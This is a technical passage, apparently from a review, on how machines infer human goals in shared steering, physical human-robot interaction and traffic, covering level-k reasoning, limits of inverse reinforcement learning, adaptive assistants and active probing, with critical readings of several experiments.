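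In a Nash equilibrium, everyone responds to what the others actually do. Level-k reasoning, a model from experimental economics, drops this assumption. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 agent chooses the best response to a level-0 agent, a level-2 agent to a level-1 agent, and so on. Each agent above level 0 assumes the others reason exactly one level below it, and may be wrong.

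The driver and assistant from the earlier example of the crowned road (a = 0.5) both have a ratio q/r of 2, and each steers with a gain of 1 in equilibrium. If a level-0 agent does not steer at all, a level-1 driver expects no help and steers with a gain of 2. A level-2 driver expects the assistant to steer with a gain of 2, and so steers with a gain of only 0.56. Levels 3 and 4 have gains of 1.35 and 0.80, and the gains at higher levels get steadily closer to the equilibrium.

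For inference, the analyst can use the earlier equilibrium formula but must replace the assistant's actual gain with the gain the driver expects, k̂:

q = k₁(k₁ + 2k̂ − 2a).

If the driver steers with a gain of 1, the estimate of q depends entirely on that expectation. The last column of the table gives the gain each driver would use on the dished road (a = −0.5) with the same weights and way of reasoning, if the assistant's weight on the offset was 2.

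| Driver's reasoning | Gain expected of the assistant | Estimated q | Predicted gain on the dished road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Level 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The analyst now must identify the driver's level, the rule the driver thinks a level-0 agent would follow, and, at level 2 and above, the costs the driver attributes to the assistant. The model still has less freedom than one that allows any expectation, because each level implies a definite k̂ on every road. Observing the driver on the dished road would therefore distinguish the three rows.

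Experience can invalidate such a comparison. After a week with the assistant, a level-1 driver will probably have noticed that it helps, and may no longer be level-1 when the analyst records the second road. The robot study included 10 practice crossings to give the participants this kind of experience with each other.

### Can behaviour reveal how a person chooses?

An analyst might hope to avoid choosing between these models by estimating the way a person chooses along with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour cannot settle both, however much of it the analyst observes. (This is Stuart Armstrong. Cade Armstrong led the work on foresight.)

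They start by describing a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They also assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

If nothing is assumed about the planner, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour. When an assistant has to act on a reward function without knowing anything about the planner, then whatever it does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

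Take the driver who steers by u = −2x on the flat road. In terms of costs, all of the following pairs fit.

| How the driver chooses | Cost function | Help the driver would want |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises the total cost | 4x² + u² | Keep the car in the middle |
| Maximises the total cost | −(4x² + u²) | Push the car away from the middle |
| Follows the rule u = −2x out of habit | 0 | None in particular |
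| Picks the cheapest input at each moment | (u + 2x)² | Leave the driver to follow the rule |

An assistant that only needs to predict the driver could use any row, but the choice of row matters when it tries to help the driver. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to learn what they prefer.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function generates the behaviour for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The habit in the third row and the reward for obeying the rule in the fourth take hardly any extra code once the program has the behaviour, so those pairs are among the simplest. Reversing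 the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes little code, so the second row is about as simple as the first.

The last premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complicated than these. A reasonable pair must specify how large each human bias is and why, for example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements about what is irrational also differ between cultures and with the order of questions, which suggests that these judgements contain information that is not in the behaviour.

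This premise is disputable, because a complicated pair could still be the simplest way to generate complicated behaviour. If the human brain contains something like goals and a process that pursues them, the reasonable pair may be the shortest program for the behaviour, and the pairs built from the behaviour would be slightly longer. The reasoning also resembles an argument few scientists would accept, that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe.

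Even so, the objection does not rule out the reversed pair, which differs from the reasonable one by only two minus signs. In physics, two minus signs that cancel do no harm, because scientists use the laws and the initial conditions together. But an assistant pursues the person's inferred reward function with its own planner, so it keeps the minus sign on the reward without the one on the planner that cancelled it.

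Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation cannot establish. The methods in the earlier sections already make such assumptions. Assuming that the driver minimises a cost rules out the second and third rows of the table, and requiring a positive weight on x² and no weight on xu rules out the fourth, because (u + 2x)² contains 4xu. Noisy rationality is a weaker assumption, but it still excludes a driver who reliably picks the worst option.

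There are many options between assuming noisy rationality and assuming almost nothing. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two that researchers have tried: adding details such as known biases to the model by hand, and learning the model of choice from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising example of the second, in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational, which serves as a normative assumption, and then adapts to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes.

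Another reply is to use evidence other than steering, such as asking the drivers what they want or watching whether they look annoyed when the assistant pushes the car off the middle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann among its reasons for learning from people's feedback instead of from demonstrations alone. But answers and frowns are behaviour too, and a person who always does the opposite of what they want might also say the opposite. The analyst still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is much easier to accept than a detailed model of how they steer, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people already share assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

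Inferring goals from stated preferences also requires a model of how people produce those preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether researchers can influence people to express their preferences more as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people.

### How wrong the account of choice can be

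An assumption about how people choose will never be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error affects the result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this for tasks with finitely many states and actions. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank all possible ways of behaving. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if the functions are exact opposites after adjusting for scale and for terms that don't affect the ranking.

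They find that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the estimate about 0.5 from the truth for some reward functions, a distance they consider very large. The problem comes from a term in Cao and colleagues' formula, v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which an analyst can add to the reward without changing the behaviour. If the true discount factor is γ and the analyst assumes γ′, a remainder of (γ′ − γ)E[v(s′)] does not cancel. Since v can be any function, the remainder can be large even if γ′ and γ are almost equal. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the dynamics.

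These are worst cases, and the one-state car shows how they differ from ordinary ones. On the crowned road, a driver with a gain of 2 and full foresight has q = 2. If the analyst takes the slope to be 0.55 instead of 0.5, the estimate falls to 1.8, an error of 10%. For a driver with a gain of 1.1, the true q is 1.21 − 1.1 = 0.11, and the same mistake reduces the estimate to zero. Here q is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in one of them can be as large as q itself.

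Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the worst cases, as long as the true one remains among them. A short list of basis functions is one such restriction, but the short list used in the robot crossings probably did not contain what the participants were minimising.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses between two lanes, and the left lane's reward is 0.01 higher. The person picks the left lane 50.25% of the time. If the right lane's reward were 0.01 higher instead, the person would pick the left lane 49.75% of the time. The analyst would need about 160,000 choices before the difference between either of these opposite preferences and an even split reached two standard errors. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with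 the reward has this weakness, including noisy rationality.

Confusing the two preferences would do this person very little harm, because they hardly care which lane they are in. But someone who cares a lot and pays little attention could produce the same percentages with a much smaller β, and the mistake would matter a lot to them.

A wrong value of β multiplies every estimated cost by the same factor, so it does no harm if the analyst only wants to know how the person ranks the options. This holds only if β stays the same throughout the recording. If a driver is half as careful on an empty road as in traffic, an analyst who assumes a constant β will conclude that staying in the lane matters half as much to the driver on the empty road.

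## Models of human teammates in shared control and traffic

Suppose the driver on the crowned road gets tired halfway through a journey and begins to correct less. The assistant has to detect this within seconds, while it can still help, so it can't wait for a recording of the whole drive. Throughout the drive, it repeatedly measures the joint movement, updates its estimate of the driver's weights, recomputes its own strategy, and steers.

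### One round of the loop

Before the driver tires, both partners steer with a gain of 1 on a road with a = 0.5, so the offset shrinks at a rate of k_D + k_A − a = 1.5 per second. Tiredness then lowers the driver's weight on the offset from 2 to 1, while the weight on effort stays at 1. The driver's best response to the same assistant falls to a gain of 0.62.

*Toward Adaptive Cooperation* describes how a machine can detect such a change. At each measurement it compares the driver's input with the one that its current estimate k̂ predicts, and corrects the estimate in proportion to the difference:

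k̂_new = k̂ − W(u_D + k̂x).

If the car is half a metre off the middle, an estimate of 1 predicts an input of −0.5. The tired driver applies only −0.31, so the estimate goes down. The size of W depends on how much is already known about the gain from recent measurements, and on a forgetting factor, which is 0.985 in the paper's simulation. Each new measurement reduces the influence of all earlier ones by 1.5%. At 25 measurements a second, the speed of the paper's real-time version, a measurement loses half its influence in 1.8 seconds. With a lower factor, the estimate would follow the driver's changes sooner but be less steady. On a straight stretch where the car hardly leaves the middle, the informative measurements lose their influence and the new ones add little information about the gain, so noise can dominate the estimate.

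Once the estimate has settled at 0.62, the machine uses the feedback equilibrium condition to compute the driver's weight:

q_D = k_D² − 2(a − k_A)k_D = 0.38 + 0.62 = 1.

The assistant can use this weight to predict how the driver would respond to any new gain it might use. To keep the offset shrinking at 1.5 per second, the assistant has to raise its gain to 1.62, because the driver's gain will then fall further, to 0.38.

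Engineers specify what they want as a "global objective", a cost function for the person and the machine together. The machine searches for the weights of its own cost function that lead to the best equilibrium under this objective. According to *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, the objective may reflect requirements from management, customers or end users. The method uses the driver's estimated weights only to predict the driver. If a driver starts correcting less to leave room for cyclists, the estimated weight on the offset falls, just as it does when the driver is tired, and the assistant pushes harder towards the middle.

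The loop also limits which estimation methods an engineer can use. Inga Charaja's bilevel search took almost five minutes on four seconds of real steering data, and a driver could tire and recover in that time. Most fast methods for games assume linear dynamics, though Karg and colleagues' online method handles nonlinear dynamics in simulation. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) takes a probabilistic approach to the same task and cites a 2021 conference paper that applied online inverse games to people in shared control.

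### When the person adapts at the same time

The driver's gain depends on the assistant's, and the assistant updates its gain using an estimate of the driver. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* compares this circular dependence to the chicken and the egg. An estimate made when the driver had a different assistant, or none, may no longer apply, so the assistant has to keep estimating while it changes its own behaviour.

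This works well if the driver adapts immediately. Suppose the assistant raises its gain to 1.62 but the driver, out of habit, keeps steering with a gain of 0.62. The formula now gives a weight of 1.76, so the tired driver seems to care much more about staying in the middle of the road. The assistant then lowers its gain to 1.20. The same steering now implies a weight of 1.24, so the assistant raises its gain again, to 1.50. The assistant's help rises and falls although the driver is steering the same way throughout.

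A slower machine would give the driver time to adjust, but it would also take longer to respond to real tiredness. The right speed depends on how fast people adapt to a changing partner, which the equilibrium model does not describe.

*Toward Adaptive Cooperation* tests its loop on a simulated vehicle with a movable arm for road maintenance. The automation steers the vehicle and a simulated person guides the arm. Halfway through the 120-second simulation, the person's weight on the arm's sideways error drops from 50 to 0.5, to represent fatigue or poor visibility, and their gain on that error drops from 3.16 to 0.72. Automation that redesigns itself every second has about one eleventh the error of automation that keeps its original gains. The simulated person switches to the new equilibrium gain, as the model assumes, so the test does not address the problem of habit.

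The paper also reports a test with a human operator using a joystick. In one section of the resulting paths, the arm is closer to its reference with the adaptive automation than without it. The test shows that the software runs in real time, but the paper does not report the number of participants or any statistics, and it leaves a larger study to future work.

Each redesign also has to keep the vehicle stable. The paper checks this by computing the joint dynamics with the latest estimate of the driver's gain. In the one-state car, the check is whether k̂_D + k_A is larger than a. If k_A alone is smaller than a, a redesign can pass this check and the car can still drift off the road when the driver lets go of the wheel.

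### Coupled steering wheels

Inga Charaja applied inverse games to a much larger set of real data, though both partners were people. The study had 26 pairs of participants. Each person held a steering wheel, and motors coupled the two wheels so that both people felt the same movement. A curtain separated them, and they were not allowed to talk. Each person's screen showed a marker that moved with the wheels and a path they had to follow.

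After about a minute of practice, the path jumped between fixed positions for four seconds, from 120° to 0°, then to −120° and back, and the analysis used these four seconds. It modelled each person as minimising a weighted sum of squared wheel-angle error, squared angular-speed error and their own squared torque, and assumed that each pair was in a feedback Nash equilibrium. Inga Charaja estimated the weights by three methods and computed the equilibrium for each estimate. The errors in the table are normalised sums of the differences between the equilibrium and the recording, so lower is better.

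| | Residual method | Maximum-entropy method | Bilevel search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error in the wheel's movement | 127.4 | 101.2 | 89.7 |
| Median error in the two torques | 166.6 | 173.2 | 144.0 |
| Average computing time | 0.04 s | 4.6 s | 292 s |

The bilevel search fitted the wheel's movement about 30% better than the residual method but took about 7,000 times as long. Its errors were still much larger than those in Inga Charaja's earlier simulations. For some pairs, no method gave a good fit.

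The model was fitted and checked on the same four seconds, so the errors do not show how well it would have predicted the next four. The recording continued for another 32 seconds with the same two people and the same wheels, and those data could have been used to test this.

The torques matter more than the wheel's movement for inferring what each person was trying to do. For one pair, the maximum-entropy method predicted an almost constant torque for the first person and compensated with too much torque from the second. Its prediction of the wheel's movement was still about the same as the bilevel search's. Either estimate could therefore be used to predict where the wheel would go, but the maximum-entropy estimate was wrong about how much torque each person applied. The residual and bilevel methods made the same kind of error for other pairs.

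People did not always behave as this kind of game predicts. In the pair that departed most from the equilibrium conditions, one person pushed against the required direction for about a second while the other compensated. The first person may have misread the path or been surprised by their partner. A cost function that includes only tracking error and effort cannot explain this push as a sensible choice.

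The equipment also introduced errors. Inga Charaja measured the wheel angles and calculated the torques from them, using the wheels' dynamics and numerical estimates of speed and acceleration. The game model treated the coupling as perfectly rigid, although it was not. The dissertation concludes that the model of the wheels was too inaccurate to show reliably how people cooperate by touch, but that a Nash equilibrium may be a reasonable assumption in some situations. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* makes a stronger claim, citing a 2009 study by Braun, Ortega and Wolpert as showing that such interactions between people lead to a Nash equilibrium.

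A steering assistant is easier to model than a human partner in one respect, because its designer knows the rule it follows. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, Na and Cole (2022) experimentally evaluated their driver model, which is based on a Nash equilibrium between the driver and an automated steering controller.

### An arm on a moving vehicle

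Varga, Inga and Hohmann (2022), in *Limited Information Shared Control*, tested how well people work with automation designed using a game-theoretic model. Sixteen people used a joystick to guide an arm on a simulated tractor along a red line, while the automation steered the tractor at 1.2 metres per second. None were professional operators or had used the simulator before. After about four minutes of practice, they tried three versions of the automation in random order, without knowing which was which.

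One version kept the tractor on its own path and ignored the arm. Another measured the arm's error and steered the tractor to help reduce it, using control gains derived from a game between the operator and the automation. A third also steered the tractor to help reduce the arm's error, but without a sensor on the arm.

It did so by inferring the error from the operator's joystick movements. If an operator moves the joystick by u = −kx, the automation can calculate the error as x = −u/k without measuring it. Varga and colleagues' version is more complex because the tractor's steering also moves the arm, but it relies on the same assumption about how the operator reacts. If the design assumes a gain of 2 and a cautious operator has a gain of 1, the automation will estimate a one-metre error as half a metre and give the operator too little help.

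| | Ignores the arm | Measures the arm's error | Estimates it from the joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracking error | 0.502 m | 0.327 m | 0.349 m |
| "How do you assess your task performance?" (0–10) | 4.94 | 7.50 | 6.75 |
| How intuitive was the support? (0–10) | 4.00 | 7.81 | 7.21 |
| How useful was the support? (0–10) | 3.50 | 7.81 | 7.00 |

The version without the sensor reduced the tracking error by about 30% compared with the version that ignored the arm (p = 0.007), and people clearly preferred the help. Varga and colleagues did not report how much effort the operators had to make.

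Varga and colleagues also concluded that the two helpful versions performed equally well, but their statistics do not support this. They used two one-sided tests, which establish equivalence only if both p-values are below the chosen threshold of 0.05. The p-values for the tracking error were 0.15 and 0.43. They mistakenly accepted equivalence because a value was above the threshold. The average errors differed by only 2 cm, but a study of 16 people does not rule out a larger difference.

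The benefit may not have come from the game model. The comparison version gave no help with the arm, so an assistant with hand-tuned gains might have done as well. The study also did not test whether estimating people's goals is useful, because Varga and colleagues chose one cost function in advance for everybody. They suggest that this may explain some of the remaining differences between the two helpful versions, and that future studies could usefully identify each operator's cost function. A suitable experiment would compare the preset weights with each person's own and keep the rest of the design the same.

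### Robots in physical contact with people

A person holding the end of a robot arm can move it in several directions, with more freedom than a steering wheel or joystick allows, and both partners can sense each other's forces. Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Game Theory for Versatile Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, combined an estimator of the person's control law with a robot controller that uses game theory to compute its response. They reported that the interaction remained stable and the partners completed the task with little effort, both in simulations and in experiments with people.

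*Toward Adaptive Cooperation* reports that Franceschi and others successfully used the method that Inga and colleagues developed for linear-quadratic games to identify human motion during work with robots. Their 2022 and 2023 papers cover both the person's control law and the objective behind it. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* argues that current model-based work in robotics overlooks how people adapt to the robot.

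The problem is still open for humanoid robots, which may carry one end of a table or help a patient stand up. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, a review by Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), describes how the forces between the partners both move the object and give each partner information about what the other intends. If the robot pulls a little to test its estimate, the person may take the pull as a suggestion about where to go. Cardona and colleagues find good methods for estimating intent, controlling the robot and modelling the person's body, but say that researchers have mostly developed them separately.

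### Sharing the road

In traffic, each driver's input moves only their own car, so the cars' dynamics are separate. The drivers still affect each other because they want to use the same space. A driver on a motorway may brake to let another car join, or speed up to close the gap, and the joining driver has to guess which.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this choice by a driver's social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how much someone cares about other people's outcomes. It takes the form of an angle φ, and the driver maximises

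cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other driver's reward).

A driver with φ = 0° is selfish, and one with φ = 45° weights both drivers' rewards equally. Suppose that if the driver on the motorway brakes, that driver loses 2 points and the joining driver gains 5. The motorway driver will brake if 5 sin φ is larger than 2 cos φ, which happens when φ is above about 22°. An observer who sees the driver brake can infer that φ is at least about 22°, if the assumed point values are correct.

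If the joining driver gains 10 points instead of 5, the limit falls to about 11°. The angle depends on how the modeller compares one person's reward with another's, and behaviour in a game cannot establish the right comparison. A selfish driver may also brake to avoid a collision. The estimate is easier to defend as a predictor of whether someone will yield than as a measure of their character.

Schwarting and colleagues estimated the social value orientation angle while the cars were moving and used it to predict their trajectories. They tested the method in simulation and on recorded human driving from the NGSIM data set. Including the angle reduced the error in the predicted trajectories by 25%. The recorded driving provides more direct evidence than a simulation can, because no game model generated the drivers' movements. The angle improved the model of those drivers, although another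 kind of adjustable parameter might also have done so.

LUCIDGames (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) estimates the objectives of other drivers with an unscented Kalman filter. The filter keeps a normal distribution over the unknown parameters, such as a driver's preferred speed. At each time step it selects a few sets of parameter values, solves the game for each, and compares the predicted movements with the observed ones. It then shifts the distribution towards the values that predicted best. This requires solving far fewer games than testing a large random sample of values would.

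A normal distribution can work poorly when a driver's behavior has two quite different explanations. If the driver may be heading for either the left lane or the right lane, the average lies between them, where the driver doesn't want to go. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) makes this general point about the filter, with multiple equilibria as an example. The tests of LUCIDGames used simulated traffic, so they don't show how well it estimates real drivers' objectives.

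### Planning with estimated objectives

Liu and colleagues use a different estimator, but their loop has the same steps as the one in the shared car. Their automated car keeps the last second of measurements and searches for the objectives that best explain them. For each guess, it computes an equilibrium and the direction in which to adjust the guess. It then plans one second ahead, assuming everyone follows the resulting equilibrium. After applying the first input, it repeats the process, starting from its latest estimate.

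The estimator also accounts for limits on what drivers can do. A driver behind a slow lorry may want to go much faster, but cannot without hitting it. An estimator that ignores this limit may infer that the driver prefers to go slowly. Liu and colleagues include limits on speed, steering and acceleration, the edges of the road and a minimum distance between cars.

They tested the method on a simulated motorway entrance with three, five or seven cars, 100 times each. The automated car was not given the other drivers' preferred lanes or speeds. They compared the method with the constrained estimator of Peters and colleagues, which leaves out the limits; a game that treated each driver's initial lane and speed as their preference; and a planner that predicted constant velocity for all the other cars. The results for seven cars were as follows.

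| Method | Collisions in 100 trials | Average prediction error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, objectives estimated with limits | 1 | 1.89 m | 0.68 s |
| Game, objectives estimated without limits | 7 | 2.01 m | 0.63 s |
| Game, objectives guessed at the start | 8 | 8.18 m | 0.03 s |
| Constant velocity | 43 | 3.07 m | 0.03 s |

The game with guessed objectives predicted the other cars' motion far less accurately than the constant-velocity model but had far fewer collisions, so prediction error alone would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order for safety. This is possible because a planner also needs to account for how other cars will react to its own moves. At a busy entrance, a planner that assumes nobody will react may find no safe gap. In the seven-car trials, the constant-velocity planner failed to find a feasible plan 848 times, compared with eight times for the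 game with guessed objectives.

However, the simulation was bound to favour the game-theoretic planner, because the other simulated drivers also followed an equilibrium, with objectives of the same form that the automated car was trying to estimate. They therefore made room when the model predicted they would. Human drivers may not, and a planner that relies on them to make room could be more dangerous than one that waits for a gap.

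Computing time was also a practical limit. The method took 0.08 seconds with three cars, which fit within the 0.1-second time step, but it took too long with five or seven. Liu and colleagues cut the time for seven cars by more than 60%, with little loss of performance, by training a neural network to supply the first guess.

Liu and colleagues also had a small wheeled robot follow a person whose destination it was not given. The robot estimated the destination and avoided collisions, and each plan took about 0.035 seconds to compute. The demonstration involved one person and no comparison method. They did not use recorded human driving, and suggest it for future work.

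Recorded driving is useful for testing predictions but much less useful for testing plans, because recorded drivers can't react to what an automated car does. If the car pulls out in front of one of them in a replay, that driver continues exactly as before. To test whether people yield as predicted, researchers need a driving simulator or a real road.

### Are simpler predictors good enough?

A machine that runs the loop fits a feedback law before it estimates any weights. As long as the person and the partner keep behaving the same way, this law is hard to improve on, and it did better than the estimated cost function in Karg and colleagues' simulation with a missing cost term. Inga Charaja fitted such laws to all 26 pairs but compared the recordings only with the equilibria, so the steering experiment does not show whether the cost functions did better than the feedback laws.

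The law should do worse once the assistant changes. With the tired driver, a machine that treats the driver's gain as fixed at 0.62 will raise its own to 1.38 to restore the old rate of 1.5 per second. If the driver's gain then falls to 0.45, as the model predicts, the offset shrinks at only 1.33 per second. The machine can measure again and raise its gain to 1.55, and after a few more rounds it will reach 1.62, the value computed from the cost function in one step. Using the cost function avoids those rounds if the driver adapts as predicted. With a driver who adapts slowly or not at all, adjusting the gain step by step may be safer, because the machine responds only to behavior it has already measured.

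*Toward Adaptive Cooperation* compares its adaptive machine only with one that never adapts. Comparing it with a machine that adapts without a cost function would be a fairer test of whether estimating the person's goal is worth the effort.

Another option is a single-agent model. If it is based on people who work alone, it will probably miss something, since many studies have found that people behave differently when they share a task. Inga Charaja reports that a 2019 conference paper on the coupled steering wheels found that the game model explained the pairs' behaviour better than an alternative model from 2018. This is evidence that the game model can explain human behaviour, but not that it can predict behaviour in new conditions.

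When the partner is a machine, the choice between a game and a single-agent model may matter less, because the designer knows the assistant's rule and can build it into the single-agent model. For the tired driver, that model gives 0.62 with the original assistant and 0.38 with the stronger one, the same as the game. A game is needed when the partner's response is also unknown, as with two people or two cars, or when the designer wants the machine's strategy to be the best response to the person's.

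In traffic, the strongest competitor to inverse methods is probably a predictor trained on large numbers of recorded drives. It doesn't assume that drivers minimise a cost, and it can learn habits that nobody thought to include in a cost function. Liu and colleagues did not include such a predictor in their comparison. Armstrong and colleagues' study of foresight used recordings of real road users, but its average improvement over existing methods also includes results from experiments with simulated robots.

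Researchers seldom check the driver models inside interactive planners against natural driving. A useful check would separately test predictions of what the driver decides to do and how they do it. One model may correctly predict that a driver will change lanes but predict half the usual distance to the car behind. Another may get the distances right on average but wrongly predict that the driver will stay in lane. Both models could have the same average position error, although an automated car alongside would need to respond very differently to the two predictions.

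## How a machine can act on an uncertain estimate of a person's goal

Even with a good model of drivers, a machine may have several plausible cost functions for a particular driver, and it has to steer before more data can show which is right. Suppose a driver behind a cyclist drifts a little to the left. The machine assigns 80% probability to the driver wanting the middle of the lane, and 20% to the driver wanting to be a metre further left to give the cyclist room. If x is the car's position in metres to the left of the middle, the driver's cost is x² in the first case. In the second it is 4(x − 1)², because a driver who is thinking of a cyclist cares more about position.

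### Choosing a position

The assistant could act on the most probable cost function and hold the car in the middle. It could instead minimise the expected cost,

0.8x² + 0.2 × 4(x − 1)²,

which is lowest half a metre to the left. Or it could guard against the worst case by making the higher of the two possible costs as low as it can. The two costs are then equal, at 0.67 m.

| Rule | Position | Cost if the driver wants the middle | Cost if the driver wants to give room | Expected cost |
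|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable goal | 0 m | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Lowest expected cost | 0.5 m | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 0.67 m | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

An assistant that acts on the most probable goal would ignore the cyclist even if the probabilities were 51% and 49%. One that guards against the worst case would put the car at 0.67 m even if only one driver in a thousand wanted to give room, because it doesn't use the probabilities. A single far-fetched goal on its list could then determine where the car goes.

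Minimising expected cost avoids both problems, but unlike acting on the most probable goal, it requires comparing costs between candidates. Behaviour reveals only the ratios between each candidate's own weights. The number 4 is therefore meaningful only if both costs use the same unit, such as the driver's steering effort. If effort bothered the second driver twice as much as it bothered the first, the 4 should be 8, and the best position would move from 0.5 m to 0.67 m.

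Averaging the targets instead of the costs would be a mistake. The average target is 0.2 m, where the expected cost is 0.54, because the average doesn't account for how much each driver cares. Averaging the targets can also be dangerous, because there may be a bollard between them.

### Responding to several candidate behaviours

The algorithm in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) minimises expected cost over a set of ways the person might behave. Before the person and the robot start work, it uses level-k reasoning to compute five human policies. The lowest-level policy ignores the robot.

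During the task, the robot holds its input constant for a short interval, 0.06 seconds in the first test. It simulates how the system would have moved under each human policy and measures how far each simulation is from the actual motion. It therefore does not need a sensor for the person's input. The robot gives policy j a probability proportional to e^(−βR_j), where R_j is the policy's accumulated error. With β = 1.2, as in the first test, two policies with errors of 1 and 2 would get probabilities of 77% and 23%.

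The robot then chooses the input that minimises the expected cost of the next interval plus an estimate of all later costs. If that estimate is quadratic and the robot approximates the motion over the interval by a straight line, the best input has a simple formula that depends only on the average of the predicted human inputs. If the robot predicts that the person is equally likely to push left or right with the same force, it therefore acts as if the person would not push at all. The average takes all the probabilities into account, but under these assumptions uncertainty about the person does not make the robot more cautious.

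Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compared this response with two alternatives that used the same probabilities. One applied the stored robot policy that matched the most likely human policy, and the other applied a weighted average of all the stored robot policies. In the test, a simulated person and the robot had to bring a standard nonlinear system with four state variables to rest.

| | Response to the whole distribution | Response to the most likely policy | Weighted average of stored responses |
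|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's accumulated cost | 112.42 | 187.62 | 155.05 |
| Robot's effort | 25.79 | 182.03 | 122.04 |
| Person's effort | 67.56 | 64.91 | 62.47 |

The new method had the lowest cost and by far the lowest robot effort, but the person had to work slightly harder than with either alternative. These results come from one starting state. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues also ran the new method from 50 other starting states, and its cost averaged 91.7 with a standard deviation of 53.5, but they don't report these figures for the alternatives.

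The comparison also doesn't show how much using the whole distribution helped, because the new method computed a fresh input at every interval while the alternatives used stored policies. A fairer comparison would compute a fresh input against the most likely policy alone. On a simulated two-joint arm, the new method's cost was 11.1, while the alternatives' costs were about 978,000 and 221,000. Differences this large suggest that the stored policies were poorly suited to the arm, whatever the robot assumed about the person.

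The estimated probabilities were accurate in some tests and poor in others. When the simulated person used level 3 in 55.7% of intervals on average, the robot's estimate was 55.5% after eight seconds. In the test on the arm, the estimate was 36% after a minute, but the true figure was 83%.

All the simulated people behaved according to policies in the robot's own bank, and Ascencio Trejo and colleagues point out that the method cannot identify behaviour outside it. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between the policies' errors, so errors of 101 and 102 give 77% and 23%, just as errors of 1 and 2 do, even though errors that large mean neither policy describes the person. A designer could have the robot also check the smallest error and assist less when it is large.

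The method also assumes the person's task and intention are known, so the robot is uncertain about how the person reasons but not about what the person wants. A designer could instead fill the bank with policies for different cost functions, but this would take more computation and possibly new training.

### Acting in order to learn

Once the system has come to rest, every policy in the bank predicts that it will stay there, so the probabilities stop changing. To learn more, a machine can use active probing, which means taking an action that people with different goals would respond to differently. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to an automated car that has to find out whether another driver is paying attention.

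The car measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally probable and zero when one is certain. At each step it plans the actions that maximise

(entropy now − entropy after the driver responds) + λ × (task reward),

where the task reward includes avoiding collisions and λ sets how much it counts. If a response moved the probabilities from 50:50 to 80:20, the information gain would be 0.28 bits. To predict responses, the car assumes that each type of driver maximises a reward function. Sadigh and colleagues estimated a general one from driving in a simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver.

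In simulation, the car edged into the other driver's lane, braked slightly in front of them, or moved forward a little at a junction. An attentive driver reacts to these moves, but a distracted one may not. In every scenario, probing gave more accurate probabilities for the driver's type than passive observation, which sometimes identified the wrong type. Sadigh and colleagues also report a significant advantage for probing in a user study where drivers either paid attention or were distracted by mobile phones.

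In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023) developed a version for games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader has a short list of cost functions the follower might have. It predicts how the follower would move under each one, then chooses its own movement so that the two most similar predictions differ as much as possible, relative to the random variation in the follower's behaviour.

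In one simulation, a driving assistant recommended a trajectory to drivers who would follow it exactly, drive more slowly or drive faster. Over 100 runs, the assistant identified the driver's type sooner with optimised recommendations than with random ones, but the advantage became clear only after six seconds. The advantage was much larger in a game where a robot was following one of three other robots. The leader controlled all three and sent them in different directions, so the follower's target soon became obvious.

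### The price of a probe

A steering assistant can test what a driver's goal is by changing its own gain. On the steep road, drivers with weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) on the offset and the assistant's steering both steer with a gain of 1 while the assistant's gain is also 1. Suppose the assistant assigns the two types of driver equal probability, changes its gain, waits for the driver to adapt, and measures the driver's new gain with a standard error of 0.1. The last two columns of the table give the driver's total cost of returning from an offset of one metre.

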